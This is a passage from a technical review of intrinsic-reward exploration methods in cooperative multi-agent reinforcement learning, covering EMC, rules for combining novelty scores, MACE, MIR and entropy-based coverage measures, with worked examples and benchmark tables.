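The main evidence comes from 17 StarCraft II maps. EMC had the best median win rate on six, fell behind on three and tied for first on the rest. Its clearest leads were on two very hard maps, one with six melee units against 24 weaker ones and the other with eight units against nine. On a third very hard map, it matched RODE, a method that learns roles for the agents.

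Removing the curiosity bonus made EMC fail on one of the very hard maps but made no difference on two easy ones. Removing the memory slowed learning on all three. Zheng and colleagues conclude that ordinary ε-greedy exploration is enough on easy maps, but the bonus may have made no difference there because its weight was so small. The starting weight was 0.05 on the three hardest maps and 0.0001 on the other fourteen. At the lower weight, an average prediction error of 10 adds only 0.001 to the reward. EMC's good results on those fourteen maps are therefore mostly evidence that the memory helps.

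### What a sum of values does with a shared bonus

Zheng and colleagues justify their choice of Q-values with a theorem from *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020). It gives the exact solution when a sum of individual Q-values, as in VDN, is fitted to a team target $y$ by least squares. For $n$ agents, in slightly simplified notation,

$$Q_i(\tau_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \tau_i,a_i\,] \;-\; \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \tau_i\,] \;+\; w_i(\tau_i).$$

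The first term is the target when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$, averaged over the other agents' actions. The second is a baseline, the target averaged over all agents' actions, multiplied by $(n-1)/n$. The last is a residue, an arbitrary amount that can differ between agents but must sum to zero across the team.

The theorem assumes that the agents choose their actions independently of one another and that every joint action occurs in the data. Only the first term depends on the agent's action, so under these assumptions a VDN agent ranks its actions by the average target that followed each of them. An independent Q-learner with the same targets ranks them the same way.

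If the team receives a bonus of 1 whatever its agents do, and the residue is set to zero, the formula gives each agent $1 - (n-1)/n = 1/n$ for every action. The shares add up to 1, and since every action earns the same credit, no agent has a reason to change its behavior. So a shared bonus does not automatically reward an agent for idling.

The three examples below involve a single decision and no task reward. In the first two, two agents each choose A or B.

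Suppose the bonus is 1 when agent 1 chooses A and 0 otherwise, whatever agent 2 does. Each agent chooses A half the time, but their choices are correlated and match in 80% of the data. An independent learner in agent 2's place would get an average bonus of 0.8 after choosing A and 0.2 after choosing B, so it would wrongly learn to prefer A. A sum of one value per agent can fit these data perfectly, with 1 for agent 1's A and 0 for everything else. Least squares finds that fit, so agent 2 gets no credit.

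The closed-form solution doesn't apply here because the choices are not independent, so we have to solve the least-squares problem itself. Using the closed form anyway would give agent 2 values of $0.8 - 0.25 = 0.55$ for A and $0.2 - 0.25 = -0.05$ for B, which repeats the independent learner's mistake.

Such correlations arise easily. If half of a replay buffer comes from a period when each agent chose A 90% of the time, and half from a period when each chose it 10% of the time, their choices match in 82% of the data, even though they chose independently throughout.

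The correct answer also takes time to learn. If training starts with all values at zero and moves in small steps, agent 2's value for A first climbs to about 0.24 above its value for B, then falls back. A bonus that fades quickly may be gone before this correction is complete. If the agents' choices always match, their contributions cannot be separated from the data, and training from equal starting values gives each agent half the credit.

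**A bonus that needs both agents.** Now the bonus is 1 only if both choose A, and all four joint actions are equally common. The closed-form solution applies. Each agent's A has an average bonus of 0.5 and its B an average of 0, while the overall average is 0.25. This gives

$$Q_i(A) = 0.5 - 0.125 = 0.375, \qquad Q_i(B) = 0 - 0.125 = -0.125.$$

| Joint action | True bonus | VDN's prediction |
|---|---|---|
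| Both choose A | 1 | 0.75 |
| One chooses A | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −0.25 |

VDN ranks the actions correctly, since both agents prefer A, but it underestimates the bonus for the joint discovery and predicts a quarter of that bonus when one agent tries alone. QMIX's monotonic mixture can represent the true values because choosing A never lowers the bonus.

As with the beam, an agent's credit depends on its partner. The difference between its credit for A and its credit for B equals the probability that the other agent chooses A. If four agents choose at random among five actions and the bonus requires all four, the difference is $1/5^3 = 0.008$, so the agents have almost no incentive to coordinate until they already do so fairly often.

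Bonuses stored in a replay buffer become stale as agents revisit the same places. Suppose the team receives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{k}$ on its $k$-th visit to a place, and the buffer keeps each bonus at its original value. After 100 visits, the current bonus is 0.1, but the stored ones average 0.186, so agents trained on the whole buffer learn a value 86% too high. A place the team has visited once has a correct bonus of 1, so it should look ten times as attractive as the familiar place, but it looks only about five times as attractive.

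A shorter buffer reduces this error but leaves the agents less experience to learn from. The last 50 visits average 0.117. Recomputing the bonus each time training draws an old experience removes the error completely, but requires running the prediction networks again. Zheng and colleagues do not say which of the two EMC does.

### Averaging against separate payments

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object to EMC's averaging. EMC computes a curiosity value for each agent, then averages these values into one bonus that rewards good and bad actions alike. Factorization can partly undo this, as the constant bonus and the correlated choices show, but it has to infer each agent's share from many episodes, when the learning system could have kept the separate values.

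Their alternative changes how the bonus enters training. Normally one team error updates every agent's network. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to $n$ separate updates, one per agent, that all use the same error. They then add each agent's own bonus $r_i$ to the error in that agent's update:

$$\delta_i = r^{ext} + \beta\, r_i + \gamma \max Q_{tot} - Q_{tot}$$

Their bonus is also in a sense the reverse of EMC's, because it rewards an agent for being predictable. They observed that in many failed StarCraft episodes, the units spread their fire over several enemies when they should have attacked the same one. So each agent gets an action model, a network that learns to reproduce its Q-values. The method shifts the coordinates of the agent's observation to show the scene roughly as a visible neighbor would see it, and feeds the result to the model. The bonus decreases as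 the distance between the model's output and the agent's actual Q-values grows.

With this bonus, QMIX beat the other methods on most of the StarCraft maps tested, and it also improved on two football tasks that reward only goals. EMC's curiosity bonus, without the memory, improved QMIX on just two of the StarCraft maps. This supports the suspicion that much of EMC's improvement comes from the memory.

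The fairest comparison keeps the predictability bonus and changes only how training adds it. On two maps, averaging the bonus across agents, as EMC does, helped both VDN and QMIX, but giving each agent its own bonus helped more. Individual bonuses also did better than global ones in an ablation in *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. But the first comparison covers only two maps, and it may not carry over to novelty bonuses, which often aren't naturally tied to one agent's behavior as a bonus for agreeing with one's neighbors is.

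The switch that opens a door upstairs shows how a shared average differs from separate bonuses. Agent 1 presses the switch half the time. When it does, agent 2 sees the door open and has a curiosity of 1, while agent 1 sees nothing new and has a curiosity of 0. Agent 2's own choice has no effect. EMC averages the two and gives the team a bonus of 0.5 whenever agent 1 presses. If the agents choose independently, VDN then correctly values pressing 0.5 above not pressing for agent 1 and assigns equal values to agent 2's actions. With separate bonuses, agent 1's is always 0 and agent 2's averages 0.5 whatever it does, so neither agent learns from the bonus that pressing the switch was useful.

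Separate bonuses also give the team's value conflicting targets. Suppose $\beta = 1$, agent 1's bonus is always 1 and agent 2's is always 0. No single team value can make both errors zero. If the values are stored in a table, the team's total settles at 0.5, while agent 1's values keep rising and agent 2's keep falling by the same amount. The values of all of an agent's actions shift equally, so its choices stay the same, but a neural network may not keep the shifts equal.

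### Before the first reward

EMC's VDN learns from the task reward alone, so it is unclear what the predictors' curiosity bonus measures before any reward has arrived.

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains what happens in Q-learning when every experience has a reward of zero. The network starts with small random Q-values. Each update moves one value toward a discounted copy of another small value, so over time all of them go to zero. A network can output zero everywhere without learning anything about how one situation leads to another.

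For EMC this probably means that the curiosity bonus appears early and then fades. At first the VDN and the predictors have different random outputs, so there is a bonus everywhere, and it falls in the places the team visits, much as with RND. But as the VDN's outputs shrink to zero, so do the predictors'. Once both networks have learned to output zero even for unfamiliar histories, a new room earns almost no bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring the ends of episodes, each full round of updates shrinks the values by 1%, so they halve in about 69 rounds. If the team finds a reward in that time, the Q-values begin to differ from place to place, which can sustain the bonus.

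Zheng and colleagues' experiments hardly test this. Their StarCraft agents earn reward for any damage they deal, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for a win. In the grid with $p = 2$, an agent that reaches the goal alone produces a reward of −2, which is still informative. Without the penalty, the grid gives no reward before the first success, but plain VDN also succeeded there.

An independent benchmark offers a harder test. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared EMC with QPLEX, the method it extends, on a range of cooperative tasks. These are some of the average returns over five runs, where higher is better:

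| Task | QPLEX | EMC |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8 × 8 grid, three agents | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Foraging, 12 × 12 grid, two agents | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Warehouse, two robots | 0.61 | 1.66 |
| Warehouse, four robots | 11.73 | 0.00 |
| Doors with pressure plates, four agents | −652 | −4,518 |
| Covering landmarks, eight agents | −13,260 | −6,219 |

EMC was behind on most tasks, including many with rare rewards, where a bonus ought to help most. It was also slow, averaging 19 days on the warehouse tasks, compared with less than three for QPLEX. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute its poor results to its reliance on Q-values, which produce misleading bonuses when agents rarely receive a positive reward. They say Q-values did guide exploration usefully in the 12 × 12 foraging task, where rewards are less rare, although QPLEX scored higher there without any bonus.

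The table can't prove their explanation. They used EMC's recommended settings for hard tasks with little tuning, and some results vary widely between runs (QPLEX's 11.73 has a margin of ±10.81). They also didn't test EMC without its memory, which could have caused some of the failures. There is also contrary evidence from the football tests in *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, where rewards were also rare but EMC explored notably well early in training. However, that paper connects the result with the episodic memory, which can only help once there is a success to remember.

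A bonus that doesn't depend on the task reward would at least be usable before the team has earned any. RND's frozen network gives different outputs for different inputs, whether or not the team has ever been rewarded. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) adds an RND bonus to the team reward in a non-monotonic version of QMIX. In preliminary experiments, more random exploration had consistently improved the non-monotonic version but had not helped the original QMIX.

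## Pooling the agents' novelty scores: which combination helps depends on the task

When each agent has its own novelty score, a designer has to decide how to combine the scores. Böhmer and colleagues took the largest one, while EMC takes an average. Neither method compares how novel a place is to one agent with how novel it is to a teammate. Iqbal and Sha based the bonus on this comparison and found that the best way to use it depends on the task.

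### Five combination rules

The score $f_j(o_i)$ measures how novel agent $i$'s latest observation is to agent $j$. In the experiments, it equals $N^{-0.7}$, where $N$ is the number of times agent $j$ has visited agent $i$'s current cell. A combination rule turns the scores $f_1(o_i), \ldots, f_n(o_i)$ into an individual bonus for agent $i$. All agents must have the same kind of observations so that each can score what the others see.

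Iqbal and Sha want a rule for combining novelty scores to have two properties. Monotonicity means that the bonus must not rise when an observation becomes less novel to any agent. Inner-directedness means that the bonus must approach zero as an observation loses its novelty for the agent that makes it, however novel it would be to teammates.

A plain average is not inner-directed. Suppose agent 1 has visited a corridor 1,000 times, so its own score is about 0.008, while agent 2's score is 1. The average is about 0.504, and it stays above 0.5 however often agent 1 returns. Iqbal and Sha tested this rule in the first version of their paper but left it out of the revised version. The agents split up, and each kept returning to a small region that its teammates did not enter. On a task where agents using the best rule found 1.98 of two treasures, agents using the average found none.

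The revised paper compares five rules. The table applies them to a cell that agent 1 has visited once and agent 2 a hundred times. The novelty scores are $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 100^{-0.7} \approx 0.04$, and the team average is 0.52.

| Rule | Bonus for agent $i$ | Agent 1 in the cell | Agent 2 in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $f_i$ | 1 | 0.04 |
| Minimum | the smallest score in the team | 0.04 | 0.04 |
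| Covering | $f_i$ if it is above the team average, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Burrowing | $f_i$ if it is below the team average, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Leader-follower | burrowing for agent 1, covering for the others | 0 | 0 |

The minimum rule sends agents to places that none of them has explored. Covering sends each agent to places that its teammates know better than it does. Burrowing instead keeps an agent in the region it already knows best, until it reaches a dead end and the bonus there runs out. Leader-follower gives no bonus in this cell because the designated leader knows the cell less well than the follower does. If agent 2 were the leader, it would earn 0.04 there and agent 1 would earn 1.

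Covering appears to break monotonicity, although Iqbal and Sha present all five rules as having both properties. Suppose $f_1 = 0.5$ and $f_2 = 0.6$. The average is 0.55, so agent 1 gets no bonus. If agent 2 then visits the cell until $f_2$ falls to 0.4, the average drops to 0.45 and agent 1's bonus rises to 0.5, even though the cell has become less novel to the team.

Burrowing has the same problem with the agent's own score. If $f_2 = 0.5$ and agent 1's score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, agent 1's bonus rises from 0 to 0.4. Leader-follower combines the two rules, so it has both problems. The paper states monotonicity as a condition on derivatives, $\partial g_i/\partial f_j \ge 0$, where $g_i$ is agent $i$'s bonus. The condition holds on either side of each jump, but the derivative doesn't exist at the jump, which may be why the violation is easy to miss. All five rules do have inner-directedness,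 since none gives an agent a bonus larger than its own score.

The jumps affect which agents earn a bonus for entering new cells. If the count includes the current visit, a cell immediately becomes less novel to the first agent that enters it than to its teammates. Burrowing therefore rewards that agent, but covering does not. A team trained only with covering has little incentive to enter new cells, although teammates will follow an agent that enters one by chance.

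### Choosing a rule by its results

A designer rarely knows in advance which rule suits a task, so Iqbal and Sha train policies for all five at once. Each agent has one network with five outputs, one per rule, and each output learns from the task reward plus 0.1 times that rule's bonus. At the start of an episode, a selector picks one rule for the whole team. The episode goes into a shared replay buffer, and all the policies learn from it. The learning algorithm computes the bonuses from the stored observations, so they don't go stale in the buffer.

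The selector keeps one number $\phi_j$ for each rule $j$ and picks that rule with a probability $\Pi(j)$ proportional to $e^{\phi_j}$. After an episode with rule $h$ and a discounted task return $R_h$, it changes these numbers in the direction

$$\nabla_\phi \log \Pi(h)\,\Big(R_h - b - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\log \Pi(h)\Big),$$

where $b$ is the average return the selector currently expects. A rule becomes more likely if it did better than expected. The last term favors rules that the selector rarely picks, and a smaller $\eta$ strengthens it.

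If each rule's return stayed constant, the probabilities would settle near $\Pi(j) \propto e^{\eta R_j}$. With $\eta = 5$, the value in the main tasks, a rule becomes about 148 times as likely as another if its return is higher by 1, but only about 1.6 times as likely if its return is higher by 0.1. In practice the returns keep changing, because each policy also learns from episodes that the other policies collected.

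The bonus therefore affects how the policies explore, but the selector chooses among the rules using only the task's reward. Until the team finds a treasure, all the rules have about the same return, so the selector picks nearly at random.

### The treasure hunts

The main tests take place in a grid of branching corridors. In task 1, the team has to collect every treasure, so the agents should spread out. In task 2, all the agents must collect the same treasure, so they should explore together. In task 3, each agent has its own assigned treasure. There are as many treasures to collect as agents, and in task 2 the shared treasure counts once for each agent that reaches it. Wormholes open from time to time and send agents back to the start. These are some of the average numbers of treasures found, over six runs:

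| Task | Independent | Minimum | Covering | Burrowing | Leader-follower | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, two agents | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.13 | 1.98 | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| Task 1, four agents | 0.84 | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.90 | 1.17 | 2.04 |
| Task 2, two agents | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.83 |
| Task 2, three agents | 2.66 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| Task 3, two agents | 1.39 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2.00 |

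Burrowing nearly solved task 1 with two agents, but on task 2 it got only one of the two agents to the treasure. The minimum rule had similar results. Iqbal and Sha explain that one agent is the first to explore every region with a treasure, so its teammates, who have never seen the reward there, no longer earn a bonus for going. This is harmless when one visit is enough, but on task 2 the team loses half of its reward.

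Covering found almost nothing on task 1. Iqbal and Sha explain that the agents kept switching regions, which slowed exploration. The lack of a bonus for new territory could also have contributed.

Comparisons across tasks are less reliable. The wormholes' chance of opening grows ten times faster in task 1 than in the other two, so independent bonuses probably did much better on task 2 (2.00 against 0.14) partly because the map was easier to cross. Iqbal and Sha acknowledge this. Comparisons between rules on the same task avoid this problem, and they gave similar results in VizDoom, a 3D environment based on the video game Doom. Among the fixed rules there, burrowing again did best on task 1 (1.94), and leader-follower did best on task 2 (1.93).

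The selector matched or beat the best fixed rule in most settings, without being told in advance which rule that was. Its result on task 3 is surprising because the agents there have separate goals, which should suit independent bonuses. Iqbal and Sha found that agents with independent bonuses sometimes forgot the way back to an area they had explored. In the two selector runs they examined, the selector had switched to burrowing by the time the team solved the task. Burrowing alone often failed because each agent committed to one region, which could be the wrong one. The selector could switch to burrowing once the agents' regions happened to match their assigned treasures.

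This advantage seems to depend on the details of the method. In the first version of the paper, agents using the selector found only 1.18 treasures on the same task, fewer than the 1.39 found with independent bonuses in both versions. The revision changed how the selector learns and replaced the average rule with leader-follower.

The selector's clearest failure is on task 2, where three agents using it found 1.80 treasures, compared with all 3.00 under leader-follower. In VizDoom, agents found 1.23 with the selector and 1.93 with leader-follower. Iqbal and Sha suggest that these settings require committing early to one strategy, while the selector has to try them all. A gridworld run lasts a million steps, or 2,000 full-length episodes, and as long as the selector picks at random, each rule controls only a fifth of those episodes.

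Switching between rules helps in a longer task, where the agents start in a central room and complete either task 1 or task 2, after which new doors open and the other task begins. Agents using the selector found an average of 4.03 treasures, compared with 3.04 for the best fixed rule, independent bonuses. With standard deviations of 0.97 and 1.33 over six runs, the difference is only about one and a half standard errors. Iqbal and Sha also lowered $\eta$ to 0.1 for this task, so an extra unit of return makes a rule only 1.1 times as likely to be chosen, and the selector keeps trying all the rules.

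A simpler alternative is to treat the team as one agent and count how often its members have occupied their current combination of positions. Iqbal and Sha tested this joint count on the two-agent versions of all three tasks, and it learned less efficiently than the selector each time. One reason is the number of possible combinations. Their VizDoom map has 780 position bins, which makes 608,400 combinations for two agents and about 370 billion for four. A joint count also gives a large bonus for any new pairing of familiar places. Two agents that each know 100 cells thoroughly can still form 10,000 pairs without reaching a new cell.

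A team trained with pooled novelty may depend on every member doing its share. *AdverSAR* (Rahman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) reused the selector with the minimum, covering and burrowing rules for a search on a 20 × 20 grid. A team of two, which searched by burrowing, found the targets in 1,625 steps on average. When an adversary replaced one member of a team that had trained as three, the other two had not finished after 18,000 steps. They may have left part of the map to the missing teammate, but the adversary may also have obstructed them. Removing the third agent without adding an adversary would have distinguished these explanations.

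### When a place stops being new for everyone

Never Give Up, a single-agent method from 2020, gives a bonus for observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode. *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL* (Hernandez, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) adapts a simplified version to a team of pursuers that earn a shared reward whenever one of them tags an evader. In one variant, a situation stops counting as novel for the whole team once $k$ different agents have encountered it.

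With $k = 1$, sharing novelty worked about as well as keeping it separate. When the agents also shared a replay buffer, returns rose faster at first with shared novelty, but separate novelty later led to higher returns. With $k = 2$ or $3$, performance was clearly worse.

Hernandez and colleagues think the novelty signal becomes less informative at higher thresholds, but the rule's definition suggests a more specific cause. With $k = 1$, the rule resembles the minimum rule, since a place stops being novel as soon as any agent has visited it. With $k = 2$, a place that only one agent has visited still counts as novel, even for that agent. The agent can keep earning the bonus by returning, as long as its teammates stay away. The average rule, which also lacks inner-directedness, failed this way in the treasure hunts.

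Sharing experience through one replay buffer for the whole team helped more than sharing novelty scores, and the best variant combined that buffer with separate novelty bonuses. Giving the three pursuers different bonus weights, which might have led some to explore and others to concentrate on the task, was no better than giving each a weight of 0.1.

The evidence comes from a single environment, with 15 runs for most variants and five for $k = 3$. Pursuit is also an odd test for shared novelty, because the pursuers often need to converge on the same place.

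### Sharing one number per step

Scoring every teammate's observation requires the agents to exchange those observations during training. *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (Jiang, Ding and Lu, 2024) studies what agents can achieve without a central trainer when each can send its teammates only one number per step. In the paper's method, MACE, each agent sends its novelty score $u_t^i$ for its own new observation. Every agent then adds up the scores and receives the sum as a bonus.

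Like the earlier shared bonuses, the sum of the agents' novelty scores keeps their incentives aligned. But it does not account for duplicated effort, because two agents that enter the same new room together earn as much as two that enter different ones. Jiang and colleagues also concede that it does not reward new combinations of familiar positions, which entropy measures of team coverage can take into account. In their comparison on one task, the sum worked better than the maximum, which Böhmer and colleagues had used.

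A sum also does nothing to identify who caused a discovery. MACE therefore adds a second bonus for influencing what teammates find later. Let $z_j$ be the discounted total of agent $j$'s novelty scores from the current step to the end of the episode. The learning algorithm can calculate it only once the episode is over, so Jiang and colleagues call this a hindsight reward. For each teammate $j$, agent $i$ receives

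$$h_{ij} = z_j \,\ln\frac{P(a_i \mid o_i, z_j)}{\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)},$$

where $a_i$ is agent $i$'s action and $o_i$ its observation.

The denominator is the probability that agent $i$'s policy assigns to its chosen action. The numerator is the probability of that action given how much novelty agent $j$ went on to find. If the action is unrelated to the teammate's discoveries, the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is zero. Agent $i$'s full reward is the task reward, plus the summed novelty, plus a weight $\lambda$ times its hindsight rewards for all teammates.

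In an invented example, agent 1 presses a switch half the time. After a press, agent 2's later novelty totals 10 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. Without a press, these probabilities are reversed. Given a total of 10, the probability that agent 1 pressed is 0.9, so its hindsight reward for pressing (before multiplying by $\lambda$) is $10 \ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 5.9$. Averaged over both totals, the reward is 4.97 for pressing and −0.55 for not pressing.

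Without the factor $z$, the average of the logarithm would be the mutual information between agent 1's action and agent 2's later novelty, a standard measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Both actions would then earn 0.37, because failing to press is as informative as pressing about what agent 2 will find. With the factor, the average becomes a weighted mutual information, in which links to large discoveries count for more. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two artificial states. When both actions are equally likely, the mutual information is 0.31 in each state, but the weighted version is 0.93 in the state where actions mostly lead to small or medium rewards and 2.17 in the state where they can lead to large rewards.

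The hindsight reward also decays without a preset schedule. Once agent 1 presses 99% of the time, what agent 2 found adds little information about whether agent 1 pressed, and the average reward for pressing falls from 4.97 to about 0.065. By then, the summed novelty or the task reward has to sustain the behavior.

However, the formula measures association, which can arise without influence. The total $z_j$ covers the rest of the episode, so it tends to be larger early on. In the grid tasks, agents observe only their own position and which doors are open, not the time. If an agent usually turns left at a crossing early in an episode and right later, turning left will be associated with a larger $z_j$ even if it has no effect on the teammate.

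The probability in the numerator also changes as the agents learn, because it depends on every agent's current policy. In the grid tasks, Jiang and colleagues estimate it by counting recent cases. Counting over the last ten rounds of experience worked best across the three tasks. The newest round alone gave noisy estimates, and the last 50 rounds included too much outdated behavior. Because novelty scores also shrink throughout training, Jiang and colleagues replace each score with one of five fixed values, according to its rank among recent scores, before counting.

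### Switches, kitchens and battles

Jiang and colleagues first tested MACE on three 30 × 30 grids with switches that open a door only while an agent stands on them. In the simplest grid, one agent must stand on a switch so that the other can enter the target room, where a second switch lets the first agent in. The hardest has three agents and four such steps. The team receives a reward only when all agents are in the target room.

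Agents that used only their own novelty solved none of the three grids. Summing the novelty scores helped, as did adding the hindsight reward to each agent's own novelty, but the full method did best on all three. In the simplest grid, a map of the hindsight reward peaks around the first switch, where agent 1's choices determine whether agent 2 can enter the next room. The summed novelty marks that area less precisely.

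Both factors in the hindsight reward mattered. The method did worse on every grid when the reward used only the logarithm, which corresponds to plain mutual information. It also did worse with only $z$, which rewards an agent for its teammates' later discoveries, even those unconnected with its actions.

The other tests used RND as the novelty score. In the cooking game Overcooked, two agents on opposite sides of a counter have to pass each other ingredients and dishes to serve one soup. MACE did best in all three kitchens, but summed novelty alone beat the combination of each agent's own novelty and the hindsight reward. Sharing the scores may therefore have contributed more in Overcooked than the hindsight reward.

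In StarCraft, how much sharing helped depended on the map. In a battle of three marines against three, agents rewarded only for their own novelty reached a 100% win rate in three of eight runs. With two marines against one stronger melee unit, agents with the same reward learned nothing. Jiang and colleagues explain that the two marines have to take turns, one running away while the other shoots, whereas in the three-marine battle each can fire without much regard for the others. MACE learned faster or won more often on all three maps they tested.

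The best $\lambda$ also varied. On the grids it was 0.01, and values ten times larger or smaller did significantly worse. In StarCraft it ranged from 0.005 to 1. With MACE, the designer no longer chooses among five combination rules but must still tune a sensitive weight. MACE has no mechanism like the selector for tuning that weight from task returns.

Communicating so little also has drawbacks. Jiang and colleagues note that the shared-goal method of Liu and colleagues, which uses the global state and replays past experience, learned two of the grid tasks from less data than MACE. MACE's hindsight reward needs fresh experience, so it is hard to combine with a replay buffer. Each agent also needs a separate probability model for each teammate, unless it uses a simpler version based on the teammates' combined novelty. That version did nearly as well in the three-agent grid.

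### Rewarding an agent for what a teammate sees

Mutual Intrinsic Reward (*MIR*; Chen, Luo et al., 2025) also rewards agents for their teammates' discoveries, but does so immediately. Each agent keeps its own novelty bonus, $r_k^I$, and receives a second bonus, $r_k^M$, equal to the largest novelty among its teammates' new observations. An agent that opens a door for a teammate therefore earns a bonus as soon as the teammate sees it open.

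Unlike MACE, the method does not check whether the agent's action had anything to do with the discovery. It does scale the second bonus by a weight that depends on the agent's own novelty:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{\,r_k^I/T}}{\sum_i e^{\,r_i^I/T}}$$

The weights add up to 1 across the team, and a smaller $T$ concentrates them on the agent whose own novelty is highest. Chen and colleagues want to stop agents from neglecting their own exploration, but the weight may give little bonus to the agent that deserves the credit. Suppose agent 1 presses a familiar switch that opens a door, and agent 2 sees the door open. Agent 1's novelty is 0 and agent 2's is 1. With $T = 1$, agent 1's weight is 0.27, so its bonus for agent 2's discovery is 0.27. With $T = 0.1$, the bonus is about 0.00005.

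Chen and colleagues added the method to two single-agent novelty bonuses, DEIR and NovelD, and tested them on 15 maps where agents open doors for one another. The team receives a reward only when every agent reaches the goal, and the maximum is just under 2. With DEIR, the method improved scores on 14 maps, in one case from 0.13 to 1.44. With NovelD, scores improved on ten maps, stayed the same on one and fell on four, all 8 × 8 or 10 × 10 cells. NovelD alone already scored between 0.85 and 1.42 on those four, so there was less left to gain. On a larger 16 × 16 map, the method raised NovelD's score from 0.44 to 1.25.

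All four maps where the method hurt need teamwork, whereas Chen and colleagues warn that it may hurt on hard tasks that don't. The scores are the best averages reached in training, without a measure of spread, so small differences mean little. On the two larger versions of one three-agent map, no method scored above 0.04. Delay may be part of the difficulty, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus is poorly suited to joint actions that take a long time to change what teammates see.

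## What should a team's exploration score measure? Joint, separate and mixed coverage (2025)

Iqbal and Sha could use the task's reward to choose among their rules for combining novelty scores. Before any reward arrives, a designer needs another standard for good team exploration. Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Task-Agnostic Exploration*, compare three definitions in a setting where agents first learn only to cover their environment, with no task reward, and a designer later trains them on a particular task. They give the example of a team of factory robots whose goals change with the market, so that learning each task from scratch would be wasteful.

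### Three kinds of coverage

Entropy measures how evenly a team spreads its visits. If $d(s)$ is the fraction of time spent in state $s$, the entropy is

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\,\ln d(s).$$

The score is zero if all visits fall on one state and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, if they are spread evenly over $n$ states. A visit count accumulates throughout training, whereas $d$ describes only the current policies' visits. A team that covers all states evenly therefore keeps its high score, however often it has visited them before.

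For a team, the result depends on what counts as a state. Joint entropy treats the whole team's situation as one state, such as "A in the lobby, B in the basement". With separate entropies (the paper calls them disjoint), each agent tries to spread out its own visits and ignores its effect on teammates. Mixture entropy pools the visits of all $N$ agents into one distribution, $\tilde d(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i(s)$, and measures how even that distribution is.

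An example with two agents and four cells shows the difference. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the agents move independently, and each spends equal time in every cell it visits.

| Arrangement | Joint | Each agent's own | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent keeps to its own two cells | 1.386 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Both agents use the same two cells | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Both agents use all four cells | 2.773 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
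| Both use all four cells, always side by side | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

In the second row the team never enters half of the cells, yet its joint and separate scores are the same as in the first row. Each agent still covers two cells, which gives four equally likely pairs of positions whether or not the agents cover the same cells. Only the mixture score depends on whether the agents divide the cells between them.

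A formula in the paper shows where the extra score comes from:

$$H(\tilde d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(d_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_i\,\|\,\tilde d)$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far each agent's distribution of visits is from the team's. It is 0.693 in the first row and 0 in the second. A team can therefore raise its mixture entropy by having each agent explore more widely or by sending the agents to different places. Zamboni and colleagues are most interested in the second way, which they call clustering.

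They also prove that, for any fixed set of policies, the three measures obey a chain of inequalities:

$$\frac{H(d)}{N} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(d_i) \;\le\; H(\tilde d) \;\le\; \max_i H(d_i) + \ln N \;\le\; H(d) + \ln N$$

Here $d$ is the joint distribution. The first step holds because the joint entropy can't exceed the sum of the agents' individual entropies. The second follows from the formula above, since a KL divergence is never negative. The third holds because pooling $N$ agents adds at most $\ln N$ to their average entropy. The last holds because the joint entropy is at least as large as any one agent's entropy.

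The last two inequalities together imply that joint entropy is at least $H(\tilde d) - \ln N$. Zamboni and colleagues count this in favor of the mixture, because a team that raises its mixture entropy enough must also raise its joint entropy. But this lower bound can be zero even when mixture entropy is perfect. If four agents each stay permanently in a different cell, their mixture entropy is perfect, at $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$, but their joint entropy is zero.

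The mixture entropy also ignores which positions the robots occupy at the same time. Suppose two robots each spend half their time at the fallen beam and half in the hall. If they always take turns at the beam, they can never lift it, but their mixture entropy is the same as if they always went there together. Trying all four combinations of positions would raise only the joint entropy. Pooled coverage therefore has the same limitation as the summed novelty of Jiang and colleagues on tasks that require agents to be in the right places at the same time.

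### Coverage on average and coverage in one episode

With an ordinary reward, a policy's expected return is the average of its returns over many episodes, but the entropy of the average distribution can be much higher than the average entropy of single episodes.

In the four-cell example with two-step episodes, if each agent visits both cells of its own half, every episode covers all four cells and has a mixture entropy of 1.386. If each agent instead visits two different cells picked at random from all four, the visits are still even over many episodes, so the average distribution also has an entropy of 1.386. But the agents often overlap within an episode, so the average entropy of a single episode is only 1.040. Mixture entropy measured over single episodes is therefore higher when the agents split up than when both roam everywhere, whereas the mixture entropy in the table did not distinguish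 the two.

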